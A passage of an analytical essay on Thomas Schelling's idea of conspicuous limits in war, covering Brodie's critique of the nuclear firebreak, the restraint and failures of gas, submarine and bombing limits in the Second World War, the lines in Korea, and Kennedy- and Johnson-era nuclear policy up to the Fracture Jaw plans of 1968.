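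| It is unique | If several lines would serve equally well, neither side knows which one the other has in mind | No attacks beyond a certain distance from the front |
| The parties recognise it in common | Each side holds back only while it expects the other to | A rule that one side announces and the other rejects |
| They can see a breach | A side that cannot see breaches may miss real ones or imagine false ones | No foreign pilots in disguise |
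| There is no obvious stopping place beyond it | Each side has more to fear from crossing a line if it cannot see where the war would stop next | A river with a second river just behind it |

Schelling called common recognition the fundamental characteristic of any limit. Being qualitative and unique matters mainly because it helps enemies recognize a limit without talking. The best reply available to Kissinger and Buzzard is therefore that governments can talk, at least before a war. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is only a number on a scale, yet drivers know exactly what it is because somebody has put up a sign. In laboratory experiments, too, a single message or a suggestion from a mediator with no power was often enough for people to settle on the same outcome.

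Someone would have to persuade both sides to accept the same limit on weapon size. Kissinger himself described Soviet propaganda claiming that any use of nuclear weapons must lead to all-out war. A cap would also favour whichever side had the better weapons below it, and in the experiments such conflicts of interest made coordination much harder. Peacetime discussion might still establish an arbitrary limit, but the 1950s proposals never led to one.

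### Brodie's case against the firebreak

By the mid-1960s the Johnson administration treated the nuclear threshold, or firebreak, as important. Bernard Brodie, the strongest critic of the firebreak, thought its supporters had taken a sound observation much too far. Schelling greatly respected Brodie and, in *A Tribute to Bernard Brodie and (Incidentally) to RAND* (1979), ranked him first among the founders of their profession, both in time and in distinction.

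He conceded to them that almost everyone must now accept that nuclear weapons differ from others in kind as well as in degree, and that calling the atomic bomb just another weapon had always been insensitive. He also granted that the distinction had grown stronger with time, and that even military officers now agreed almost unanimously that nuclear weapons did not belong in small operations. But he did not think this meant the United States ought to promote the distinction, or fight a large conventional war in Europe to preserve it.

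Brodie complained that people had only intuition behind their claim that using a nuclear weapon would set off uncontrolled escalation. There might be excellent reasons never to use one, but those were not evidence that escalation would follow. Fear could just as well limit escalation, since a leader who dreads nuclear weapons is less likely to fire one automatically, even in reply to another. In a 1963 article that the U.S. Naval Institute quotes, he saw no reason to think that going from one division to thirty was any less shocking or dangerous than introducing a nuclear weapon.

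Schelling's argument doesn't depend on automatic reactions. Two frightened governments may both want to stop and still not know where. But Brodie's comparison exposes a gap. The number of divisions is itself a matter of degree, with no obvious stopping place between one and thirty, so a government that relies on the firebreak could drift into an enormous war before it reached any line.

He also attacked the usual argument against a limit on yield, that the enemy might mistake a small bomb for a larger one, or pretend to, and reply with something bigger. He observed that nobody who made this argument seemed to ask whether the enemy would *want* to reply with something bigger. An enemy eager to end the war has every reason to give a doubtful explosion the benefit of the doubt. This is a good answer to people who object that yield is hard to measure, but it weakens Appendix A much less, because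 Schelling had kept ease of detection separate from the need for a difference in kind.

Brodie proposed instead to judge what the enemy wanted. He argued that if Soviet troops were only probing to see whether the West would resist, a forceful response would make them retreat, and using or threatening to use tactical nuclear weapons might end the fighting rather than spread it. He accused the firebreak's supporters of relying on a mechanical barrier. As he described their theory, both sides would escalate freely up to the nuclear line, then stop because they were so grateful it existed. He admitted that the firebreak's supporters would not accept this description, and it is something of a caricature, since Schelling never claimed that a line would work regardless of what governments wanted.

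Brodie's own approach would be hard to carry out, because leaders on both sides would have to read each other's intentions correctly in the middle of a crisis. He also relied on American nuclear superiority, which he expected to make Soviet leaders the more reluctant side at every step. That superiority did not last. CSBA's *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks* describes how the distinction between usable conventional arms and unusable nuclear ones became conventional wisdom in the West, especially after the Soviet Union reached rough nuclear parity.

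Brodie's most damaging objection was that a firebreak could weaken deterrence. A firebreak works only if the enemy believes in it too, and Brodie reported that Soviet military writers had been sceptical of American distinctions between nuclear and non-nuclear war and had even derided them. He thought this was lucky for the West. The Soviet Union had stronger conventional forces around Berlin but did not try to use them there during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, apparently because its leaders thought any fighting with Americans was extremely dangerous. If they had trusted the firebreak, they might have acted more aggressively. Brodie even wondered whether China had entered the Korean War partly because it had watched the Americans fight for five months without nuclear weapons.

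Schelling's fifth test explains why this objection has force. The line between peace and war is also a difference in kind, and crossing it is frightening because nobody can be sure where the fighting will end. A well-established nuclear threshold gives the fighting an obvious place to stop. Strengthening the threshold may therefore make a conventional war slightly more tempting but less likely to turn nuclear. Brodie and the firebreak's supporters disagreed about which danger was greater, and he called this an honest conflict of goals. Soviet restraint over Cuba and Berlin cannot settle the disagreement, because the two armies never fought and so never tested the nuclear line.

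A state might also draw the line somewhere else. *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare* (2021) distinguishes a firebreak based on the means of attack from one based on its effects. A government that judges an attack by its effects might treat a devastating conventional strike on its homeland as grounds for a nuclear reply, while the attacker believes it has stayed on the conventional side of the line. The limit could then fail even if Schelling is right that everybody knows the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons.

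Whether a nuclear war would have any stopping places of its own is still disputed. The Heritage Foundation (2025) maintains that limited nuclear war is unfamiliar but not improbable, and Gyamba (2026) recommends Kissinger's 1957 book to policymakers, especially in de facto nuclear weapon states. The best candidates for stopping places are differences in kind rather than caps on yield. Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, suggested further firebreaks of this sort, such as sparing the two main powers' homelands or sparing cities, as CSBA recounts. Schelling's own argument about borders supports the first of these. His claim that the first use *may* destroy the main inhibition is therefore easier to defend than a claim that nothing could stop the war afterwards. A nuclear war fought entirely outside the American and Soviet homelands would have at least one recognisable stopping place, although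 West Germans might not have considered it limited, because their country would have been the battlefield.

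## Poison gas, Korea and the limits that failed in the Second World War

Nobody has fought a nuclear war with rules, so evidence on whether enemies can keep to a tacit limit has to come from other weapons and other kinds of limit. Schelling relied mainly on two examples. Germany and the Western Allies had stocks of poison gas in the Second World War but did not use it against each other, and in the Korean War both sides kept the fighting close to Korea. Other limits in the Second World War were also well known but broke down within a year.

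### Why "no gas" was easier to keep than "some gas"

Armies had used gas on a large scale in the First World War, and governments expected to face it again. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited its first use, and Britain and Germany exchanged pledges to observe that ban when war broke out in 1939. In the extracts from *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria reprints, Schelling argues that the treaty does not explain the restraint that followed, because it only gave governments an agreement they could keep if they chose to, and only the fear of gas in return enforced it. He regarded the real agreement as largely tacit.

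Schelling listed some conceivable alternatives to "no gas", such as gas only against soldiers, gas only for defending forces, or no gas without warning. He thought many of them might have been fairer. But like a cap on yield, any of them would have been hard to infer from the attacks themselves, whereas "no gas" left much less to guess. Troops gassed while landing on a beach could not have told whether the enemy meant to use gas only in defence, against soldiers anywhere, or without limit. A rule that favoured defenders would also have helped Britain in 1940 and Germany in 1944, so neither side could have relied on the other to keep accepting it.

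In his Nobel lecture, Schelling noted that Eisenhower, who as president compared nuclear weapons to bullets, had earlier commanded the Allied armies in western Europe. As far as Schelling knew, Eisenhower never proposed treating gas the same way.

The political scientists Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the absolute form of the rule owed much to luck. The Hague Conference of 1899 banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had developed one, and the delegates agreed largely because they did not think the ban mattered much. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the gas-warfare lobby exaggerated the dangers of gas to win tariffs and keep their departments alive, and frightened the public into demanding a ban. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended a "some gas" rule, which would treat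 gas like any other weapon and forbid its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, ignored this advice and pushed through a complete ban on first use. The treaty never came into force, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

"No gas" was an obvious stopping place in 1939 partly because several treaties already contained versions of it. Gas is therefore a less pure example of tacit bargaining than Schelling's account suggests, though it fits his view that talking about a line beforehand can strengthen that line.

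### The lines across Korea

In Korea the limits were mostly geographical. American aircraft did not bomb across the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China, and the United States used no nuclear weapons. By Schelling's account, the other side did not attack American bases in Japan or bomb anything in South Korea, including the vital port of Pusan, and it attacked American ships at sea only from the shore. Within these limits both armies fought as hard as they could.

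Schelling called the Yalu "doubly distinctive" because it was both a river and a national border. The 38th parallel, which had divided North and South Korea before the war, follows no natural feature, but it was on everybody's map, and Schelling thought this strongly favoured a stalemate there. He saw the main alternative as the waist, where the peninsula narrows north of the parallel. The waist offered a shorter line to defend, and an army could advance or retreat to it without seeming to intend to go further.

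In the strangest example, from his Nobel lecture, Schelling said that Chinese planes based in Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their American targets. This maintained the rule that their raids came from North Korea, and the Americans never bombed the airbases in China. If the story is true, the pilots took the trouble to keep up a fiction because the rule was useful to both sides. But Schelling gave no source, and the story is slightly at odds with his earlier statement that the enemy bombed nothing in South Korea, unless all the targets were further north or at sea.

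These lines held less well than the examples suggest. North Korea started the war in June 1950 by crossing the 38th parallel. United Nations forces crossed it going north that autumn and continued past the peninsula's waist. China sent an army over the Yalu, and Chinese and North Korean forces crossed the parallel going south that winter. Schelling attributed China's intervention mainly to the military need to stop the Americans from conquering all of Korea, rather than to an American breach of a rule. The front eventually settled near the parallel, but the 1953 armistice line follows the positions the armies held.

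Schelling's theory explains American restraint at the Yalu better than it explains where the armies stopped. Korea had at least three conspicuous lines, and in hindsight one could have made a case for any of them. Both sides also had reason to fear a larger war, since the Soviet Union had a few atomic bombs and many troops in reserve. This fear gave them a motive to limit the war, and the river was a conspicuous place to set the limit.

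### Submarines and bombers

Between the wars, governments singled out three ways of fighting as inhumane: gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships, and the bombing of civilians. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, the political scientist Legro (1994) compared how Britain and Germany treated all three. He found that at the start of the war both governments recognised a distinct limit in each case and wanted to keep it, but they kept only the limit on gas.

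Britain and Germany both accepted the London Protocol of 1936, which prohibited a submarine from sinking a merchant or passenger ship without first providing for the safety of the people on board. Following this rule was dangerous for the submarine, which might meet an aircraft or a warship while it waited. Hitler nevertheless ordered his captains to obey, because he hoped to avoid a serious conflict with Britain and America.

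On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia* northwest of Ireland, killing 112 people. The submarine's captain, Lemp, said he had mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. According to Legro, the liner had its lights on and was not zigzagging, the evening was clear, and Lemp had come close enough to see that it had no guns. Hitler and the head of his navy were convinced that no German submarine could have done it. The British government called the sinking deliberate and adopted defensive measures, some of which went against the spirit of the protocol. German submariners cited these measures when they asked for more freedom, and by October Germany was attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction.

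The limit on bombing lasted longer. Britain and Germany had no treaty on it, but at the beginning of the war they agreed not to bomb undefended civilians and cities. Historians still argue over whether the German raids on Warsaw and Rotterdam broke this rule, because both cities were arguably defended. In May 1940 British bombers raided Mönchengladbach, the first time possibly by accident, and Germany did not retaliate. On the night of 24 August, twelve German bombers missed aircraft factories and oil refineries about twenty miles east of London and hit London instead, killing four people. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and about 100 British bombers set out for Berlin. Legro dates the end of restraint to the reprisals that followed, while RAND describes the move to indiscriminate air warfare as gradual.

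Schelling's distinction between "none" and "some" helps explain why the limits on submarines and bombing held less well than the one on gas. Submarines were allowed to attack warships without warning but not merchant ships, and bombers were allowed to hit factories but not homes. A captain looking through a periscope had to decide what sort of ship he saw, and a bomber crew at night might not know what lay below. Nobody had to make a comparable judgement about whether they were using gas. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because British and German forces sometimes behaved differently under the same rule.

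### What the armed forces wanted to do

Legro attributes the differences to military culture, an armed service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. He claims that a service seizes on an enemy's accidental use of a forbidden weapon if the weapon suits its idea of war, and otherwise plays the accident down.

The German submarine force had trained its crews to attack shipping aggressively and taught them little about telling targets apart. The Royal Navy believed in battleships and saw submarines as a weaker country's weapon, useful mainly for gathering intelligence and occasionally attacking warships. One of its submarines also made a fatal mistake in the first days of the war, but the victim was another British submarine. In December 1939, HMS *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* 2,000 yards away. It surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the rules required, but a German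 aircraft drove it off. *Salmon* could legally have sunk the *Bremen*, because the liner was carrying troops.

The positions were reversed in the air. The Royal Air Force had spent twenty years preparing to win wars by bombing the enemy's industry and morale. Hugh Trenchard, its longtime chief, put the effect on morale at twenty times the physical damage. The German air force mostly expected to support the army, and in May 1940 it was doing so in France. Legro argues that this difference explains why Germany overlooked the bombs on Mönchengladbach but Britain did not overlook those on London.

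Neither army liked gas. The Germans relied on fast-moving attacks, which gas would have slowed down, and British officers disliked the civilian chemists who came with it. So both sides disregarded accidents that could easily have served as a pretext:

- In September 1939 Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jasło and killed several Germans. The German army assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda.
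- In 1941 German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but the Germans decided that the evidence was insufficient and did nothing.
- In December 1943 German aircraft hit an American ship at Bari in Italy that was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. About 1,000 civilians died in the town, as well as soldiers, many of them from the gas. The Allies tried to keep it secret.
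- At Anzio a German shell hit an Allied gas store, and the cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his opponent that it was an accident, and the German commander believed him.

Bernard Brodie later predicted that an enemy who wanted to avoid escalation would behave this way, giving an ambiguous explosion the benefit of the doubt. These incidents also complicate the idea that a limit is safer when everyone can see a breach. The limit survived because officers who saw what looked like a breach chose to treat it as something else.

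Legro's theory matches the outcome in all seven of the situations he compares. The more common view, that armed forces push for escalation wherever they have the weapons and the plans, matches three. This is impressive, but Legro assigned the predictions himself, and knowing what an organisation did makes it easier to say what it believed. Governments also had other motives. Hitler wanted peace with Britain in 1940 so that he could turn east, which was reason enough to ignore a few bombs, at least until it became clear that July that Britain would fight on. Churchill expressed interest in bombing Berlin in July 1940, a month before any bombs fell on London, though Legro thinks the air force had already shaped his views.

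Schelling's theory explains how a conspicuous line helps each side predict where the other is likely to stop, while military culture helps explain whether either side wants to stop there. An officer who believes in bombing cities may recognize the line without wanting to stop at it.

### Gas against people who could not reply

The limit on gas was also narrower than "no gas", since Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. This suggests that countries kept to the rule only where they feared retaliation, and that the line itself did little to restrain them.

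Price and Tannenwald think that fear of retaliation only partly explains the restraint. They note that American forces did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, where it would have been very effective. They say the Americans did not have to fear a gas attack in return, which is truer of the end of the war than of 1942, when the British army still worried that Japan might use gas in India. Concern for Japanese soldiers cannot explain the restraint either, because American troops used flamethrowers in those caves, as Legro notes. Price and Tannenwald also ask why governments should have dreaded a reply with gas more than a reply with incendiary bombs. They conclude that people had come to see gas as a forbidden weapon, and that this had kept armies from adopting it as standard equipment.

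They also explain the exceptions. The 1899 declaration applied only to wars among the countries that signed it, and observing the prohibition became part of being a "civilised" nation. Italy defended its conduct by saying that Ethiopia had not shown itself worthy of that rank. The line European governments recognised among themselves therefore gave little protection to people they regarded as outside their society, even though everyone knew the difference between gas and high explosive.

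Breaches of the limit on gas did not destroy it, which is some evidence against Schelling's warning that the first use of nuclear weapons might remove the main inhibition. Armies used gas throughout much of the First World War, and Italy used it again only a few years before the Second, yet the rule held between Britain and Germany from 1939 to 1945. Iraq used gas in its war with Iran in the 1980s, but admitted this only in the last year of the war and still said that it supported the general rule. After the 2013 gas attack in Syria, Price (2013) argued that the attack was strengthening the taboo, because both sides in the civil war denied responsibility and much of the world was outraged. Denials are weak evidence of restraint, since the people who made them may have used gas anyway, but they do show that the accused still expected others to condemn it.

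### The trouble with choosing limits that held

Schelling noticed poison gas and Korea because restraint had lasted in both cases. Even if clear limits were no more durable than vague ones, some would still last, and anyone looking for successes would find them. To measure how much clarity helps, we would have to compare the share of clear limits that held with the share of vague ones that held, and Schelling's two examples provide neither figure.

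Legro's comparison is fairer because he took the three methods of warfare that governments had condemned before the war, whether or not the restraint lasted. One of the three limits held. Three cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and he has no similar set of vague limits to compare them with. But they show that two governments can recognise a limit, want to keep it, and still see it fail within weeks.

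A limit may not need to be simple if enemies negotiate it in advance. Schelling noted that the countries fighting in the Second World War followed the Red Cross rules on prisoners and hospitals to a remarkable extent, even though the rules were detailed enough to cover how to mark a hospital roof. (Germany's treatment of Soviet prisoners was a terrible exception.) Everyone had access to the rules beforehand, so nobody had to guess them from the enemy's behaviour.

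Schelling is probably right that a limit must stand out when enemies do have to guess. In these cases, they never settled on a hard-to-describe rule without talking. But the London Protocol was easy to describe too, and it failed because German submariners wanted to sink merchant ships and the British would not treat the first sinking as a mistake. If the nuclear threshold has lasted longer, that must be partly because of what governments and their armed forces wanted, and what they feared would happen if they crossed it.

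## How the Kennedy and Johnson administrations reinforced the line

When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, he inherited a policy of treating nuclear weapons as available for use like other munitions. His successor, Lyndon Johnson, told a crowd in September 1964 that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon (Johnson, 1964, *Remarks in Cadillac Square, Detroit*). The two administrations built up non-nuclear forces, put locks on warheads and signed a treaty against most kinds of nuclear test. They also moved many more tactical nuclear weapons into Europe and kept secret orders that let commanders fire nuclear weapons if the president was dead or out of reach. Schelling's Nobel lecture covers very little about the European deployments and the secret orders, though it covers much of the rest of this record.

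### More soldiers, fewer desperate choices

Opposition to nuclear weapons now came from the Pentagon, and Schelling gave most of the credit to Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968. To gauge roughly who mattered, Schelling counted index entries in a history of nuclear decisions by McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson. Eisenhower's secretary of state, Dulles, had 31 entries, and his defense secretary, Charles Wilson, had 2. McNamara had 42, while Secretary of State Dean Rusk had 12.

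Berlin had shown why the Pentagon might want an alternative. The city lay deep inside East Germany, surrounded by much larger forces from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. If those forces had destroyed an American division on the road to Berlin, the president could have either given up the city or used nuclear weapons. Kennedy enlarged the conventional forces in Europe in the summer of 1961 because he wanted "a wider choice than humiliation or all-out nuclear action", as American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence* quotes him. In 1962 McNamara began pressing the NATO allies to spend more on conventional forces too. By the administration's own count, the army had gained 100,000 men by 1964 and grown from 11 combat-ready divisions to 16, and the air force had grown from 55 tactical fighter squadrons to 79.

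These forces matter to Schelling's argument because a government can keep to a limit only if it can bear the consequences of doing so. A government that expects to lose every conventional battle must eventually accept defeat or use nuclear weapons, and its enemy knows this. Extra divisions postpone that choice. Because they are expensive, they also show more convincingly than a speech that the government is preparing to fight without nuclear weapons.

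McNamara went further in private, advising both presidents against using nuclear weapons first, according to *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012). He had trouble persuading others. The Pentagon's Office of Joint History (2011) recounts that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, worried that their civilian superiors lacked determination. West Germans dreaded a long conventional battle on their own territory, and the strategy NATO finally adopted in 1967 was a compromise, according to *NATO nuclear strategy and the adoption of ‘flexible response’*. Burr considers this strategy a major step away from an automatic nuclear reply to a conventional attack.

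### Gavin's case that little changed

The policy of meeting each attack with a suitable amount of force became known as flexible response. The historian Francis Gavin challenged the usual account of it in an article, *The Myth of Flexible Response* (2001), and again in a 2012 book. As Hymans, Long and colleagues (2013) summarise his argument in *H-Diplo Roundtable Review*, the Kennedy administration never committed itself to serious conventional combat in defence of NATO because keeping American troops in Europe sent dollars abroad and it was very worried about the balance of payments. In this account, Kennedy, like Eisenhower, relied on being ready to use nuclear weapons first, including against Soviet nuclear forces.

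In his 2026 essay on Schelling, Gavin gives a further reason why American presidents had to avoid convincing everybody that they would never cross the line. West German leaders needed to believe that the United States would use nuclear weapons if the stronger Warsaw Pact armies attacked. Without that assurance they might have wanted nuclear weapons of their own, and a nuclear-armed West Germany could have caused a crisis or even a war with the Soviet Union.

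Some of the planning fits Gavin's account. A study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) imagined a large conventional attack on Europe in 1967, in which NATO turned to tactical nuclear weapons when it could not hold. But this scenario was written for analysis and is not evidence of what Kennedy or Johnson would have ordered. *Continuity and Change* also stresses how much cost shaped McNamara's choices, but concludes that Kennedy did shift away from a policy centred on nuclear forces.

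Flexible response was a substantial change, even though Gavin argues persuasively that the United States did not expect to win a big European war without nuclear weapons. The 1953 policy made nuclear weapons available as soon as fighting began, whereas flexible response held them back until other defences were failing. By holding them back, the United States treated them as different in kind from other weapons. Even the threat to use nuclear weapons first depended on the line, because it frightened the enemy partly by being a threat to cross it.

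### What the Soviet aircraft were for

Throughout the 1960s the official Soviet position was that a war in Europe could not stay non-nuclear. But Schelling noticed that the Soviet Union spent heavily on preparing for a non-nuclear war, especially on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs. He reasoned that this ability would have been "utterly useless" in a war bound to become nuclear, so Soviet leaders must have thought that both sides might refrain from using nuclear weapons, and that this possibility justified the expense.

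Arms control usually means limits on the weapons that countries own or deploy, but Schelling also applied the term to both sides' spending on forces that would let them fight without nuclear weapons. He considered this build-up the most important East–West arms understanding of the Cold War, except possibly the 1972 treaty on missile defences. He thought it was as real as a signed treaty, even though one side denied taking part.

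The spending has other possible explanations. Gavin points out that the Warsaw Pact already had far stronger conventional forces around Berlin when the crisis there began in 1958, so most of that strength cannot have been a response to McNamara. The Soviet Union also needed an army to control eastern Europe, and used it in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. These facts explain the tanks and infantry better than they explain the bombers, which are Schelling's best evidence.

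But the bombers could have been useful even in a war that later became nuclear. If Soviet planners expected NATO to hesitate for a few days before using nuclear weapons, they could have used those days to destroy the weapons on the ground with conventional bombs. They may also have prepared for a non-nuclear war because they thought they would win one. Schelling could accept this motive, since on his theory enemies keep to limits out of self-interest. But "arms control" would be an odd description of a plan to bomb the other side's nuclear weapons before it could fire them.

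Schelling gave no figures for the Soviet spending and cited no Soviet planning documents. His inference that Soviet planners took a non-nuclear phase of war seriously is a good one, but aircraft that can carry conventional bombs do not show that the planners meant to keep the whole war non-nuclear. His description of the spending as reciprocal also depends on how much the American side was doing, and if Gavin is right, it was doing less than it said.

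### Locks on more and more warheads

Many American warheads in Europe were there to arm allied forces. A frightened officer, a thief or an ally acting alone might have tried to fire one. The Kennedy administration responded with the permissive action link, which keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. The first ones were little more than combination locks on the control and firing systems. According to Schelling, the American government recognized that warheads need exceptionally secure custody in 1961, some fifteen years after it first had them.

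Custody rules could be strict even at home. The National Guard, the part-time forces of the states, manned more than half of the air defence units in the continental United States, but as late as January 1969 its members could not take custody of the nuclear warheads on their anti-aircraft missiles because they were not employees of the Department of Defense. A detachment of federal troops at every site controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead, according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978).

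Locks and guards helped ensure that any use of a nuclear weapon would be a government decision. An enemy that sees a nuclear explosion cannot see who authorised it, and may mistake one officer's act for policy, as the British government did after the sinking of the *Athenia*. A lock makes that mistake less likely, though it does not stop a president from crossing the line.

The number of weapons behind the locks kept growing. In June 1962 the Pentagon asked Kennedy to approve sending out more nuclear weapons for American forces. Bundy was anxious to avoid major new political commitments, and the White House spent months asking for details. On 26 December Kennedy refused and kept the existing limits. But weapons for allied forces continued to arrive under a separate order, and by December 1963 Western Europe had 60 per cent more tactical nuclear weapons than in 1961, though the government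 has censored the totals.

In June 1964 Johnson approved a plan that more than doubled the number of weapons set aside for allied forces and assumed that the total American stockpile would grow from 25,914 weapons to 30,162. These deployments had to follow the policy on locks. Johnson was uneasy about the growth, and told the secretaries of state and defense to ensure that large stockpiles abroad did not add to world tensions or raise the risk of an accident or a war. The following March, State Department officials tentatively accepted that the United States had a "de facto" commitment to arm the nuclear units that its allies had already acquired or begun to acquire. American officials felt bound because they had let the allies expect these weapons.

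A country can own many nuclear weapons and still use none, so the growth does not show that the line had weakened. It does show that the administrations were preparing to fight on the other side of it. In October 1964 McNamara set out three ways of using nuclear weapons without starting an all-out war:

- a demonstration with low-yield weapons in one small area
- selective strikes across the theatre, but only west of the Soviet Union, for a few days at most
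- a nuclear battle lasting less than a few weeks, aimed at the enemy's front-line troops and immediate reserves

McNamara was looking for stopping places beyond the nuclear threshold, and at least one of them, the Soviet border, was a distinct line. Such places could have made the threshold less frightening to cross. McNamara also thought that NATO already had more weapons in Europe than it could use and that any future change should be a reduction. When the Pentagon looked into reductions in 1968, after he had left, the Joint Chiefs opposed any cut in Europe.

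### A treaty about milk

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. Four years earlier, Schelling had predicted that an agreement to suspend tests would strengthen the distinction between nuclear weapons and all others. The treaty suited his argument well because it banned even the smallest nuclear explosion in the open air but put no limit on conventional explosions.

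Johnson defended the treaty on other grounds. He told the crowd in Detroit that it had slowed the poisoning of the air and the milk that children drank, and that mothers should not have to fear having a deformed baby. Fallout was a good reason to stop testing in the atmosphere, and it is enough to explain why the treaty allowed underground tests. The treaty's effect on the nuclear threshold was probably a by-product. Even in the much later debate over a comprehensive test ban, Schelling never heard either side argue that one would strengthen the convention against using nuclear weapons.

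In a January 1964 message, Johnson listed the treaty alongside another recent gain, the emergency communications link between Washington and Moscow known as the hot line. The link meant that the two governments would not have to rely entirely on guessing each other's intentions in a crisis, but it did not mark nuclear weapons as different from other weapons.

### Nineteen peril-filled years

Johnson's most quoted remarks on the subject are a few sentences in the Detroit speech, which is mostly about jobs, justice and national unity. He said that no nuclear weapon was conventional and that "for 19 peril-filled years no nation has loosed the atom against another." He called breaking that record "a political decision of the highest order" and said it would lead to blows and counterblows whose outcome nobody could know.

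Schelling was particularly struck by Johnson's mention of nineteen years. He took Johnson to be implying that the United States had resisted the temptation to use nuclear weapons for all that time, and that it, perhaps together with the other nuclear powers, had built up an investment in not using them. That record would then be part of what made using them such a grave decision, whatever the size of the bomb or the value of the target.

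By "investment," Schelling meant something that still has value, unlike the unrecoverable costs that economists usually advise people to ignore. After nineteen years without nuclear use, governments have more reason to expect restraint from each other than they did after one. A government that breaks the record destroys that expectation for everybody, and rebuilding it might take another nineteen years, if anyone could rebuild it at all. Schelling later asked whether Richard Nixon, as president in 1970, would have been as impressed by a nineteen-year gap if Truman had used nuclear weapons in Korea. He did not know, and allowed that using them in Korea might have made people abhor the weapons even more.

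Johnson did not mention an investment. Just before the remark he said that a first nuclear exchange would kill 100 million Americans and more than 100 million Russians, and just after it he warned of uncontrolled escalation. Fear of a general war would be enough to explain the whole passage. But the word "peril-filled" favours Schelling's reading, because it suggests that governments had been tempted during those years and had held back.

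Johnson also made the record look more consistent than it was. In another speech, he said that every American president had drawn the same conclusion about nuclear war, and quoted Truman and Eisenhower. Truman's words, that such a war was "not a possible policy for rational man", apply much better to a full-scale exchange than to a single small bomb. Eisenhower had publicly compared nuclear weapons to bullets. Johnson helped to establish the practice by describing the previous nineteen years as if it were already settled.

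Johnson was also running for re-election against Senator Barry Goldwater, a Republican who had suggested letting NATO commanders decide when to use tactical nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms* (1964), in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*, reported the Detroit remarks as an indirect reply to Goldwater. Johnson's aides had seen him as a target as early as 20 July. Campaigns & Elections' *Daisy Petals and Mushroom Clouds* quotes a telephone call that day in which George Reedy told Johnson that people thought Goldwater "pretty reckless" and suggested using what he had said about the test ban. According to Time's *The Fear & the Facts*, Goldwater's running mate responded by joking that a commander under attack might have to reach Johnson while he was driving through Texas at 100 miles an hour.

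The electoral motive does not make the statement less important. A president who speaks in a public square during a campaign can expect foreign governments to hear him, and to know that others have heard him. A private memorandum to McNamara would have done much less to create common knowledge.

### Orders for a dead president

Johnson also told the Detroit crowd that no president could divest himself of responsibility for the decision to use nuclear weapons. But on 26 March that year, he had approved secret instructions that let senior commanders use them after an attack if the president was dead or unreachable. Burr shows that Johnson understood these instructions to be basically the same as the ones Eisenhower had approved and Kennedy had continued.

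Some arrangement like this is hard to avoid if the country is to be able to retaliate after a surprise attack on Washington. But these instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, no matter which had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. A commander who obeyed them could have been the first to cross the nuclear threshold and could have destroyed a country that had not attacked.

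Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing the instructions on 14 October 1968, and he agreed the next day. Commanders could now make a limited response against the appropriate country, and had to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy as national security adviser, called the old arrangement "dangerous". Burr wonders why nobody changed it while McNamara was in office. For almost eight years, the two administrations had told the world that nuclear weapons were different while keeping emergency orders that could have led to a nuclear response to a conventional attack. Secrecy preserved the enemy's expectation of restraint, although that expectation was partly mistaken.

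### Fracture Jaw

In January 1968 North Vietnamese troops were massing near the American base at Khe Sanh in South Vietnam, and Johnson feared a disastrous defeat. In *How Close Did the United States Actually Get to Using Nuclear Weapons*, Milonopoulos (2018) uses documents from Johnson's presidential library to reconstruct what followed.

On 1 February General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked the commanders in Vietnam and the Pacific whether the area had suitable targets for nuclear strikes. Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the Pacific commander, replied that a secret group in Okinawa was already working on a plan, codenamed Fracture Jaw, though he thought nuclear use very unlikely. The next day Rostow warned Johnson of a possible crisis in which the generals would ask for nuclear weapons, but did not mention the plan. Johnson spoke to Wheeler that evening, and Wheeler then forwarded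 a message from General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam. Westmoreland did not expect to need nuclear weapons, but he thought that if the situation changed dramatically, "either tactical nuclear weapons or chemical agents would be active candidates".

Planning went on for another week, and by 10 February Westmoreland had approved his part of the plan. Meanwhile, Senator Eugene McCarthy, who was challenging Johnson for the Democratic nomination, said in an interview broadcast on 9 February that he knew of demands for tactical nuclear weapons, and another senator wrote to the secretary of state about similar rumours. Johnson was furious to learn how far the planning had gone and sent word to shut it down. Wheeler told Sharp not to forward any plans, and on 12 February Sharp ordered all work on Fracture Jaw to stop and told everyone involved to keep silent about it.

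Johnson told reporters on 16 February that, as far as he knew, the Joint Chiefs had never considered employing nuclear weapons. Milonopoulos thinks Johnson chose his words carefully and that the Chiefs had considered only deploying them. That reading is generous, since fifteen days earlier Wheeler had asked about targets and the pros and cons of using the weapons.

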